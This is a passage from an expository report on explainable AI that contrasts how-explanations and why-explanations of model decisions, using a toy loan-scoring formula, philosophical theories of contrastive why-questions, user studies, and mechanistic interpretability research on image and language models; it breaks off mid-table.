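# How-explanations and why-explanations of machine-learning decisions

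## What the two kinds of explanation are

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a score or a decision, using a rule that a training procedure has fitted to past cases. People who receive these outputs, or who have to answer for them, often want an explanation, which the field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to supply. In that field, "explanation" can mean at least two things. A *how-explanation* describes the process by which a model produced an output from an input. A *why-explanation* describes what made the difference between the actual output and a stated alternative.

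A small invented model is enough to show both. A bank scores its loan applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × income + 3 × savings − 4 × missed payments

Income and savings are in tens of thousands of euros, and missed payments are a count. The bank grants a loan if the score is 10 or more. One applicant earns €40,000, has €10,000 in savings and has missed one payment, so her inputs are 4, 1 and 1. She scores 7, so the bank refuses her the loan.

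The how-explanation is the sum 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 − 4 × 1 = 7, which is below 10. One why-explanation is that with no missed payment her score would have been 11, and she would have had the loan. Another is that €10,000 more in savings would have brought her score to exactly 10. The how-explanation gives the whole calculation, which doesn't depend on what the applicant hoped for. The why-explanation about the missed payment leaves out nearly everything the model did, and it makes sense only in contrast to the loan she did not get.

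### The contrast inside a why-question

The idea that a why-question contains an unstated alternative comes from the philosophy of science. An older view, due to Sylvain Bromberger, treated "Why P?" as the word "why" followed by a statement P, which the question presupposes to be true. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) argued that this view is incomplete, using an example he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why it was the apple he ate, or why he ate it rather than, say, handing it back to Eve. P is the same in all three readings. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the third but doesn't explain why he chose the apple, since any fruit in the garden would have satisfied his hunger. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* makes the alternative in the first reading explicit by asking why Adam,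 rather than Satan, ate the apple.

Van Fraassen expands the why-question to "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that speakers usually leave unstated because the context makes them obvious. Writers on AI mostly use a simpler pair of terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The *fact* is what happened, and the *foil* is the alternative the question contrasts it with. For the applicant, the refusal is the fact and a granted loan is the foil.

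The choice of contrast can decide whether a why-question has an answer. Van Fraassen imagines a mother who asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if she has just heard that everyone in his country club had it too, and is comparing him with them, there is no answer, although no fact about the mayor has changed. Similarly, if the loan applicant asks why the bank refused her when it accepted somebody with exactly her figures, no why-explanation exists, because the model's formula gives the same decision for the same figures. The right response is to tell her that one of her premises must be false.

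In this theory, context also determines what kind of factor counts as relevant. Van Fraassen borrows a case from N. R. Hanson in which a man dies in a road accident. A physician gives the cause as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the turning. These answers do not simply add up to a longer one, because the planner imagines the shrubs gone but the brake unchanged, while the carriage-builder imagines a working brake but the same shrubs. Van Fraassen concludes that even an omniscient being, with all the information needed for any explanation, would not have an explanation until it had a particular interest. On that view, a full log of everything a model computed provides information for an explanation but is not itself one.

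Van Fraassen acknowledges that the contrast class does not settle what it takes for an answer to favour the fact over the foil. Hannson proposed that the answer should make the fact more probable than the average alternative, but van Fraassen rejects this because taking vitamin C would then explain recovery from a cold even if vitamin C does nothing. Lipton later proposed that the answer must cite a causal difference between fact and foil, and his proposal has had the most influence in computing.

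The computer scientist Tim Miller did the most to bring it there. His review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and his main finding is that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one event happened instead of another. He also reports that people select one or two causes out of very many and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. He describes explaining as a social exchange that depends on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes. His running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why a picture shows a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to point to the animal's six legs. Wings, eyes and stingers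 also matter to whether something is a beetle, but the question does not call for them.

Miller's account is still the standard starting point, and *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), for example, builds its experiments on it. However, nearly all the evidence in his review concerns how people explain human behaviour and everyday events. Miller infers that the same habits govern what people want from a machine, and he presents this as a sensible place to begin. He also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber dispute the central claim that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and that a good answer then follows an unbroken causal chain up to the fact. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* disagrees, holding that even the bare question about Adam can take a contrastive form. If Van Bouwel and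 Weber are right, a question that begins with "why" can sometimes be a request for a how-explanation.

### Process and mechanism

Van Fraassen and Miller both define explanation in terms of why-questions, so the philosophy of mechanisms is a better source for defining how-explanations. It developed around sciences like neuroscience, where explaining a phenomenon often means breaking down whatever produces it into its parts. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) applies the philosopher Carl Craver's account of mechanisms to AI. Craver defines a mechanism as "entities and activities organized such that they exhibit the explanandum phenomenon", where the explanandum phenomenon is the one to be explained.

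In the loan model, the entities are the three inputs, the three weights and the threshold. The activities are multiplying, adding, subtracting and comparing. The organisation is which weight goes with which input, and the order of the activities. A how-explanation must include all of these. Many applicants will have been told some version of "The bank took account of your income, your savings and your payment history." By this standard that is not a how-explanation, because it lists some of the entities but leaves out what happens to them.

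A how-explanation can also describe what took place at different levels, such as the applicant's sum, the lines of program code or the voltages in the processor. Yao's comparison is that nobody needs the movement of electrons to explain how a program functions, even though the program runs on them. More detail doesn't always make an explanation better, because a pattern that is clear at one level can be lost at the level below. A how-explanation can also be about either the model in general (the formula) or one run of it (the sum that came to 7). Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, make the same distinction, describing the demand for explanations as a demand to know either how a trained model functions in general or how it behaved in a particular case.

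### Justification

When the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she may instead mean "What gives you the right?" That question asks for a *justification*, a reason to think that the decision, or the rule behind it, is right. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, distinguishes justification from explanation because a justification concerns why a decision is good and need not describe how the person or system reached it.

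The bank might say that people who have missed a payment default more often, and that a lender may fairly take this into account. If true, these claims give the formula some support. Neither the sum nor the fact that the missed payment made the difference supports it, because both would be just as accurate if the formula deducted the four points for living in the wrong street. Yao therefore puts justification in a separate category, role-explanations, which set a model in the social context of its use.

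Part of the trouble is that "why" can mean both "how come?" and "what for?", a point Miller takes from Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, with no purpose behind it, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. Both questions apply to a trained model. If someone asks why the formula takes off four points for a missed payment, the "how come?" answer might be that this number fitted the past cases best, while the "what for?" answer is that the bank wants its money back.

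Even careful writers confuse the two. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021), a technical sequel to the review, introduces an explanation as "a justification or reason for a belief or action", which is close to what the review advised against. The confusion has practical consequences. The review allows that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better than the true cause. Someone who mistook such an explanation for a how-explanation would come away with a false belief about the model.

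### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

The words "how" and "why" entered computing as commands in expert systems, programs mostly of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with if-then rules obtained from specialists. The best known is MYCIN, from Stanford. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes it as a rule-based system to help doctors select antimicrobial therapy, with a question answerer and a status checker that let physicians follow both the advice and the reasoning. The program asked the doctor for one fact after another, and instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY to ask why it needed that fact. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply. HOW worked in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rules that had established it.

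If the loan model had worked this way, an applicant asked "How many payments have you missed?" could have typed WHY and seen the term that subtracts four points for each missed payment. That term is part of the process, so by the definitions above, both of MYCIN's commands returned parts of a how-explanation, despite their names. However, as Miller notes in the 2021 paper, MYCIN's explanation module also let users ask the contrastive question "Why didn't you do X?", which states a foil explicitly.

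In 1983, two researchers complained that the rules could not supply justification. William Clancey had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule advised against tetracycline for young children. The program could display the rule on request, but it did not contain the medical reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A student who knows only the rule cannot tell when it would be sensible to break it. William Swartout, who worked on programs that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, similarly argued that a program can replay its own steps, but the knowledge that made those steps reasonable stays in the programmer's head. In both cases the trace was accurate but lacked the justification its readers wanted.

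### The same words in other hands

Papers still use "how" and "why" inconsistently. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) uses "how" for a description of the whole model and "why" for a description of a single prediction. Under those definitions, the loan formula would be a how-explanation, and the applicant's own sum, 8 + 3 − 4 = 7, would be a why-explanation because it concerns one case. In this report, both are how-explanations, and a why-explanation is one that has a foil.

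Miller's review instead sorts questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. What-questions require only associations between events. How-questions require simulating a change to the situation to see whether the event still happens, and he includes "what if?" questions in this group. Why-questions require undoing what happened and simulating other causes in its place. "What if I had missed no payment?" is therefore a how-question, although its answer is word for word the why-explanation given to the applicant above. Mittelstadt and colleagues separate how a model functions from "how it behaved, and why". None of these schemes is wrong, but a finding that users prefer "why" to "how" explanations could mean at least three things, depending on whose definitions the experimenters used.

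### Whether the distinction is shallow

Usage is so loose that there may seem to be no real difference between the two kinds of explanation. Christoph Molnar, in *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, remarks that "how" questions can usually be turned into "why" questions. For example, "How was my loan rejected?" becomes "Why was my loan rejected?". This is hard to dispute as a remark about English. Even a fully contrastive "why" question can be answered by describing a process. When a user asks Miller's imaginary arthropod program why it inferred eight legs instead of six, it replies that it counted them, and highlights the legs on the picture.

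A more serious version of the suspicion draws on Temple (1988), *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, which argued that the contrastive and plain readings, properly understood, are equivalent. "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why is it the case that P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about a slightly longer statement. In the applicant's case, a refusal already rules out a grant, so "refused and not granted" adds nothing to "refused", and a full answer would be the whole sum. The why-explanation would then be a how-explanation with most of it missing.

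Lipton's reply, as Miller reports it in the 2021 paper, is that the two questions call for different answers. Explaining the single statement that a barn burned down and did not stay standing would require listing every cause of the fire, including oxygen, and explaining why barns do not usually burn. Nobody who asks wants all that. Temple's defenders could say that this shows what people like to hear, not what their question means. The philosophical dispute may well remain unresolved, but someone who has to write an explanation needs to focus on what people want to know.

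The loan model gives a firmer reason to keep the distinction. Suppose the bank accepted two other people: the applicant's friend, who has the same income and savings but no missed payment and scored 11, and her sister, who has the same savings and the same single missed payment but an income of €55,000 and scored 10. The bank refused the applicant and accepted her friend because of the missed payment, but it refused her and accepted her sister because of the income. The correct why-explanation depends on whom she is compared with, while her own sum stays the same, so rewording "how" as "why" doesn't remove the distinction.

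Each kind can also exist without the other. If the formula had ten thousand terms instead of three, a complete printout would be a perfect how-explanation, but hardly anybody could use it to find out why they were refused the loan. Conversely, a person who could resubmit the application with the missed payment set to zero would learn that this changes the decision, without seeing the formula. Miller cites Wachter and colleagues, who argue that such explanations can be enough for people to understand and contest a decision without access to the mechanism. Molnar also relies on the difference. He advises keeping explanations short and contrastive, except for people who are debugging a model or are legally required to specify every influencing feature. They need what he calls a complete causal attribution, and he tells them to ignore the rest of his advice.

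The sceptical view is partly right. Anyone who knows the whole process can, with enough patience, work out any why-explanation from it, as the loan model shows. And on Craver's account, as Yao describes it, a cause is relevant only if it makes a difference to the contrast somebody has in mind, so the choice of what to include in a how-explanation also depends on a contrast. The two kinds overlap in how people produce them, but they still differ in what would make an answer wrong. A how-explanation is wrong if it misdescribes the process, while a why-explanation is wrong if the factor it names did not separate the fact from the foil.

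### What a feature-influence explanation looks like

The most common explanations are *feature-influence explanations*, which are lists or charts that give each input feature a number for its influence on one output. A typical chart has a horizontal bar for each feature. The bar's length shows the size of the influence, and its direction or colour shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output. The refused loan applicant would see three bars, for income, savings and missed payments. When the input is a photograph, the features are pixels and the chart is a coloured overlay on the picture. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe one widely used class of methods behind such displays as approximations that assign each feature, such as a person's age or a particular pixel, a single importance weight. Two of the best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case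 in question, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Because the bars resemble the terms of a sum, a reader can easily take them for an account of what the model computed. A reader can just as easily take the longest bar on the side of refusal for the reason the applicant was refused, and charts seldom include a note on which reading their makers intended.

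## Finding out which question is being asked

Anyone explaining a model's output should establish what the question is before choosing a method. That means finding out the fact, the foil and what the person asking wants to do with the answer. A bank clerk who skips this step can easily give an accurate but useless explanation. For example, telling a refused applicant that she missed a payment doesn't help if she is comparing herself with her sister, who had also missed a payment but got the loan.

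When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the exchange to show how an answer can address the wrong foil. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His answer is probably true, and it would be a good why-explanation for somebody planning a robbery.

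### How people guess the foil

The person answering usually has to guess the foil, and the best clue is what surprised the asker. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), a paper on explanations from household robots, describes a robot that puts a cake outside. A user who asks why most likely means "instead of where I expected it", for example in the fridge. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) applies the same idea to bank loans. A person needs an explanation when her beliefs did not lead her to expect the prediction, and a suitable explanation resolves that puzzle. Identifying the puzzle also helps in choosing what to leave out, because a model with thousands of features has far more true counterfactuals than anybody could read.

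But "what the asker expected" could mean what seemed likely beforehand, or what seems, once the outcome is known, to have been the likely alternative. Besch and Gerstenberg set out to separate these. They wrote 15 short scenes (five situations in three versions each) and recruited 200 adults in the United States. In one situation, Sally and Frank are in a room with a window and an air conditioner, and the versions differ in who wants cooler air and which method would work better. Each participant read all 15 scenes but answered only one kind of question about them:

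- *Foil selection* (51 people): someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" Did they mean why Sally did it instead of Frank, why she opened it instead of not opening it, or why she did that instead of turning on the air conditioning?
- *Prior expectation* (49 people): what could happen next? These participants did not know that Sally would open the window.
- *Closeness* (48 people): given that Sally opened the window, which alternative is closest to what happened?
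- *Hindsight expectation* (52 people): given that Sally opened the window, what could have happened instead?

The researchers compared how many people chose each option in each group. The share choosing an option as the foil correlated at .82 with the share who thought, in hindsight, that it could have happened instead. The correlation was .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 72%. In a second analysis, which predicted individual choices, hindsight expectation did much better than treating the three options as equally likely, while prior expectation did worse than this baseline.

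One scene suggests why the outcome matters. Only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. At first, a reader might expect Frank to do something. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader can infer that she was hot too or was doing Frank a favour, and it now seems odd that she did not use the air conditioning. Besch and Gerstenberg think that people update their picture of the scene in this way before they settle on a foil.

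Nobody had really asked about Sally in the experiment, so it measured which foil people agree on, not how often they would correctly identify the foil a real questioner had in mind. Some of the advantage of hindsight may also come from wording, since the hindsight question and all the foil options contained the word "instead". Participants chose from three ready-made options about human actions, and they read the question, whereas a speaker could have shown which foil was meant by stressing "Sally" or "window".

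For a bank, the most important limit is that participants were told to assume the asker knew what they knew. A clerk who knows the formula finds nothing odd in a refusal at a score of 7. The applicant may know only that she has a steady income and that her friend got a loan. To guess her foil, the clerk has to work out what else could have happened given what she knows, which is harder than what the participants did.

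### Whether language models can guess it

Many people now ask chatbots why-questions, so Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four large language models. Each model answered every question about every scene 50 times. Each answer was a single letter, given with no memory of the model's other answers.

| Model | Scenes (of 15) in which its commonest foil matched people's | Variation in its foil choices accounted for by its own hindsight answers |
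|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 3% |

With three options, picking at random would match people in about five scenes, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models did fairly well, but their distribution of answers still differed from people's much more than the two halves of the human sample differed from each other.

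Besch and Gerstenberg call the link between the models' expectations and their foil choices "inconsistent". They mean that a model's answers about what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foil that the same model chose, not that it gave different letters on different tries or disagreed with people. The link was moderate in two models, weaker in Mistral and absent in Qwen. For all four, the expectations predicted individual choices no better than assigning equal odds to the options. So although Llama picked the human foil in 12 of 15 scenes, its stated expectations did not account for most of its choices.

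The researchers also suggest that the models' choices follow likely sequences of words that happen to overlap with human judgments. The models' single-letter answers cannot establish that, because we can't tell from them how a model made its choice. GPT-5.2, the newest of the four models, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. Even so, somebody who wants a why-explanation from a chatbot should state the foil.

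### "How?" or "what for?"

Dennett pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", an ambiguity that arises before any question about the foil. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, tested whether people notice this. They showed 100 adults why-questions and had them choose whether the asker "really" wanted to know the answer to a "how" question or a "purpose" question. For animals ("Why does the mononykus have such a long tail?"), participants chose purpose 86% of the time. For artefacts, such as a baking tool full of holes, they chose purpose 95% of the time. For non-living natural things, such as pointy rocks, they chose "how" 87% of the time.

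In another experiment, Joo and colleagues gave a new group of participants only the answers and asked which question, without the word "why", might have led to each. Participants mostly gave purpose questions for answers about purposes and how-questions for answers about mechanisms. A third group saw no why-questions and chose which question they would rather have answered. Their preferences followed the same pattern: 75% for purpose with animals, 92% for purpose with artefacts, and 80% for "how" with rocks and similar things.

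Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022) ran a larger follow-up with 880 participants, reported in *Understanding “Why”*, and found that people endorse an answer about purpose, even an explicitly non-causal one, as long as it fits the question they think the asker has in mind. On their view, someone who likes the answer "so that it can keep its balance" may not be confused about what causes tails, and may like the answer because it tells them what they wanted to know.

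Joo and colleagues conclude that "why" is ambiguous in meaning but not in practice. Their results are evidence against the idea that listeners are normally unsure what is being asked. However, participants had only two readings to choose from, and neither was a contrast or a request for justification. In Besch and Gerstenberg's scenes, where all the options were contrasts, the likely meaning of the same sentence changed with the facts around it. Listeners can also agree with each other and still be wrong about what the asker meant, and even for animals about one choice in seven was for the other reading. For someone who has to explain a decision, a firm expectation may be worse than noticeable ambiguity, because a clerk who feels sure what the applicant meant has no reason to ask her.

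It is unclear which expectation a machine-learning model would trigger. A model is an artefact, which suggests that people would expect a purpose, and Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) list purposes among the ways people may explain what a self-driving car does. But if a training procedure set the four-point deduction for a missed payment, nobody chose that number the way a designer chooses to put holes in a baking tool, and its origin is closer to that of the pointy rock. Joo and colleagues' examples also concern lasting features of a thing, whereas the applicant is asking about an event. I suspect that "Why does the formula count missed payments?" sounds like a question about purpose, and "Why did you refuse me?" much less so, but these experiments tested neither kind of question.

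### When the output is a surprise

If surprise prompts why-questions, a surprised user should want a why-explanation with the expected output as its foil. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, tested this with 181 participants and a program that classifies texts. Participants saw the program's outputs with either a "factual" explanation, which gave the reason for the output, or a "counterfactual" one, which gave the reason for that output instead of another. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs.

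Only half of this was right. Factual explanations did suit expected outputs. Neither kind seemed appropriate when the output was unexpected, although the counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what was needed. Riveiro and Thill found this somewhat surprising given the kind of social-science research that Miller reviewed.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) next described situations with a text classifier and asked people what explanation they would want. One group picked a type of explanation from a list, and the other wrote freely. When the output was as expected, most participants wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the input had led to it. When the output was unexpected, those with a list disagreed about what they wanted. Those who wrote freely slightly favoured an account of how the system's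 internal workings had led to the output, which is a how-explanation.

This is only weak evidence against the view that surprised people want contrasts. The lean was slight, and only 55 people wrote freely, according to *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024), a set of slides on both studies. The slides list the options as factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. An account of the internal workings is not among them, which may partly explain why the two groups differed. The slides also state the 2021 predictions in terms of correct and incorrect outputs, so the surprising outputs were the program's mistakes. Somebody who sees a program put a text in plainly the wrong class may well wonder what is broken inside it, whereas the applicant can't tell from a refusal whether anything went wrong. Riveiro also suggests that people may first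 want to learn how a system works, and find counterfactuals useful once they have the basics.

People also ask for explanations of predictions that don't surprise them. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, draws on interviews about both expected and unexpected predictions. When a prediction was expected, one interviewee might "not even waste my time" on explanations. But another, considering an AI estimate of a house price, wanted reasons to show anyone who complained of overcharging. A third, with diabetes in the family, wanted to know which parts of the health record had mattered most, so that they could change things in future. Neither of these two was surprised, so an explainer could not have guessed a foil from a thwarted expectation. They needed different explanations because they had different plans. Defending a house price takes something close to a justification,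 while lowering a health risk takes knowing what would make a difference.

### What people affected by decisions ask

Experimenters usually supply the questions, but in *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask their own. They interviewed 24 people about either an algorithm that predicts a person's employment prospects or a health wristband for the care of older people. They recruited the participants through a job agency and from an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Participants had to decide whether the system should be adopted, and could question one of the researchers about it in two 15-minute sessions. In the first session they asked whatever came to mind, and in the second they also had a list of sample questions from earlier research.

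Participants asked not only how the systems computed their outputs but also about the data, how people would use the system, and the setting in which it would operate. Schmude and colleagues sorted these questions using three stances that go back to Dennett. An alarm clock's buzzing, for example, can be explained from each stance. From the mechanical stance, it buzzes because a circuit closed; from the design stance, because alarm clocks are designed to buzz at the set time; and from the intentional stance, because its owner wants enough time before work. Participants who thought a system risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked more about how it operated.

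If that pattern carries over to loans, an applicant who suspects the bank of treating people like her unfairly will not be satisfied with her own sum, or with learning that the missed payment made the difference. She is asking about intentions and probably wants a justification. But twenty-four interviews are too few to show how strong the pattern is, and the participants were judging a system before its adoption. No decision had gone against them, so they had no fact to contrast with a foil.

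The participants also became more confident after hearing the answers, even though they had trouble judging how well they understood. So a clerk shouldn't take a satisfied nod as proof that they found the right question.

### Asking the applicant

It is better to begin with open questions than with a menu, since the people in Riveiro and Thill's study who wrote freely asked for something that the list did not offer. A bank that sends its refusals by automatic letter has to guess, but it can name the foil it has assumed, so that the applicant can see whether it is hers. A clerk who can talk to her might ask:

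1. **"Which result are you asking about?"** She may mean the refusal, but she may also mean the missed payment on her record. If she does not recognise it, the bank should check its data before explaining anything.
2. **"What did you think could have happened instead?"** If she thought she would get the loan, the missed payment and the €10,000 of extra savings are both possible answers. If she thought that a person would look at her case, no figure in her application can explain the difference, and she needs to hear how the bank makes its decisions.
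3. **"Are you comparing yourself with anyone?"** A comparison with her friend needs a different answer from one with her sister.
4. **"What would you like to do with the answer?"** If she wants to check the bank's arithmetic, she needs the whole sum. If she wants to apply again, she needs to hear about savings, because she cannot undo a missed payment. If she wants to argue that the rule is unfair, she needs the bank's reasons for having it.

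## Giving a how-explanation

The writer of a how-explanation must decide how much of the process to include and at what level to describe it, then check that the description is true. This is easy with the loan formula, which fits on one line, so the applicant can redo the sum herself. Most of this section is about models whose calculations people cannot redo themselves.

### When the whole model fits on a page

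In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2020) grades models by how well a person can follow them. A model is *fathomable* if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it bit by bit but would lose track of the whole, as with a linear formula of several thousand terms or a very long list of rules. A deep neural network is neither, but Zerilli still calls it *tractable* because it is a closed set of operations that a computer can carry out.

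A how-explanation can include the whole of a fathomable model. For a long rule list, it is usually enough to give the rules that applied to the case and the number of other rules. Neither approach works for a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which are the weights and other numbers set in training. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 5,500 years.

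A reader with unlimited time still would not find the list informative. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that each input to a linear model has its own separate effect, while in a non-linear model the effect of changing one input depends on the others. Under the loan formula, a missed payment takes four points from every applicant. Suppose instead that savings reduced the penalty to 4 × missed payments − 2 × savings, with a minimum of zero. One missed payment would then take four points from someone with no savings, two from someone with €10,000, and none from someone with €20,000. A reader could no longer tell from the 4 on the printout what a missed payment does. A deep network contains a vast number of such dependencies, with each layer feeding the next.

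Philosophers disagree about whether such a printout would explain anything. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that it would. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one rating, they would list every weight and connection, the values of the input image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. They count this list as an explanation because the rating follows from it by deduction. In their view, the list's length makes it harder for people to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

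Páez objects that nobody can relate the learned weights to the features of the image. He adds that nobody can verify which weights produced the rating, because many different settings would give an equally accurate model. That is true for outsiders, such as a patient or a loan applicant, but an engineer with the model file can read off the weights, even though training could have ended with different ones.

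Erasmus and colleagues are right that the printout is an explanation, but it is nearly useless to a reader, as a printed formula of ten thousand terms would be. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. A reader given the printout has the model again and still has to find out what it does. Erasmus and colleagues call this work *interpretation*, which means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

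### Choosing a level

A network, like the loan model, can be described at several levels, from a box with inputs and outputs down to currents in a chip. Erasmus and colleagues recommend stopping at the level that people in the field treat as unproblematic. For the mammogram network, that means nodes and layers, unless there is some sign that its ratings depend on the hardware. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives two cases where slow processing could cause a mistake: a large language model running on a smartphone, and a self-driving car whose processor is too weak for its image recognition.

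Single neurons are often a poor level of description too, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, dealt with this in a small model. They redescribed the activity of a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 *features*, which here means patterns spread across many neurons, not inputs like income. Individual features corresponded to things like DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human rater working blind found them much easier to interpret than the neurons. The level of description was partly up to the researchers, because they could choose how many features to look for. A small set gave a coarse but clear picture, and a larger set brought out finer distinctions.

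Rabiza suggests giving explanations at different levels for different readers, with parameters and internal structures for developers and a simplified outline for everyone else. This is sensible if the outline still describes the process. He also cites the view that lay people prefer explanations that reduce a model to a few weighted inputs. Such a list is not a how-explanation at any level, because it leaves out what happens to the inputs.

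### Taking a network apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* examine a trained network's internal parts to work out what procedure it has learned. They find components, propose what each one does, and then intervene on them to see whether the output changes as predicted. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) compares this to how biologists study an organism. The parts acquired their roles through training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to discover those roles by experiment.

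One how-explanation describes a *circuit*, a group of connected neurons that together do one job, in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that made each neuron as active as possible, and grouped the neurons in the first five layers by what they responded to. Some seemed to detect curves. The researchers traced the connections from these neurons back to the input. In their proposed sequence, neurons that respond to simple edge-like patterns feed others that detect fragments of lines. These feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine to form the full curve detectors.

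Olah and colleagues then tested the proposal. The neurons responded to curves in ordinary photographs, but they might have been detecting particular curved objects. The researchers therefore made artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons responded to those as well. Finally, one of the researchers built a curve detector with the same structure, setting its weights by hand. It responded to test images much as the trained circuit did. The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, yet a few English sentences can describe its algorithm.

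Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilding a severe test, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed it. But it shows only that the proposed steps are enough to produce the behaviour. The evidence that the trained network actually takes those steps comes from the connections the researchers traced.

For language models, researchers rely more on intervention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It might have memorised this, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. To find out, they went through these steps:

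1. They trained a *replacement model* that imitates the original but uses 30 million internal features, many of which people can interpret, in place of its neurons.
2. They traced which features were active for this prompt and how each affected the others and the output. Where the replacement differed from the original, they added a correction term, which nobody can interpret.
3. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning, with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital".
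4. They read a hypothesis off the resulting diagram. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".
5. They returned to the original model, suppressed one group at a time, and checked whether the other groups and the output changed as the diagram predicted.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" was largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. However, they also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so "It works out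 the state and then the capital" is accurate but incomplete.

They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But their technique holds part of the network at set values during an intervention, so some of the internal effects are bound to agree with the diagram. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

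The method also often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), so a bank could not do this for every customer's letter.

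### The foil inside a circuit study

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Researchers looking for a circuit often measure the difference in score between the right answer and a particular wrong one. This difference fixes how much more probable the right answer is:

P(Austin) / P(Sacramento) = e^(score of Austin − score of Sacramento)

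With this measure, anything that raises all scores equally cancels out, as it should, because it changes no probabilities. But the measure also introduces a foil into the how-explanation, and the choice of foil can affect which components seem to matter.

Consider an invented model, far simpler than Claude, in which every city starts with a score of 2. A "Texas" part adds 4 to cities in Texas, and a "capital" part adds 3 to state capitals. Switching off each part in turn gives these scores:

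| | Austin | Sacramento | Houston | Austin's lead over Sacramento | Austin's lead over Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts on | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Texas part off | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Capital part off | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

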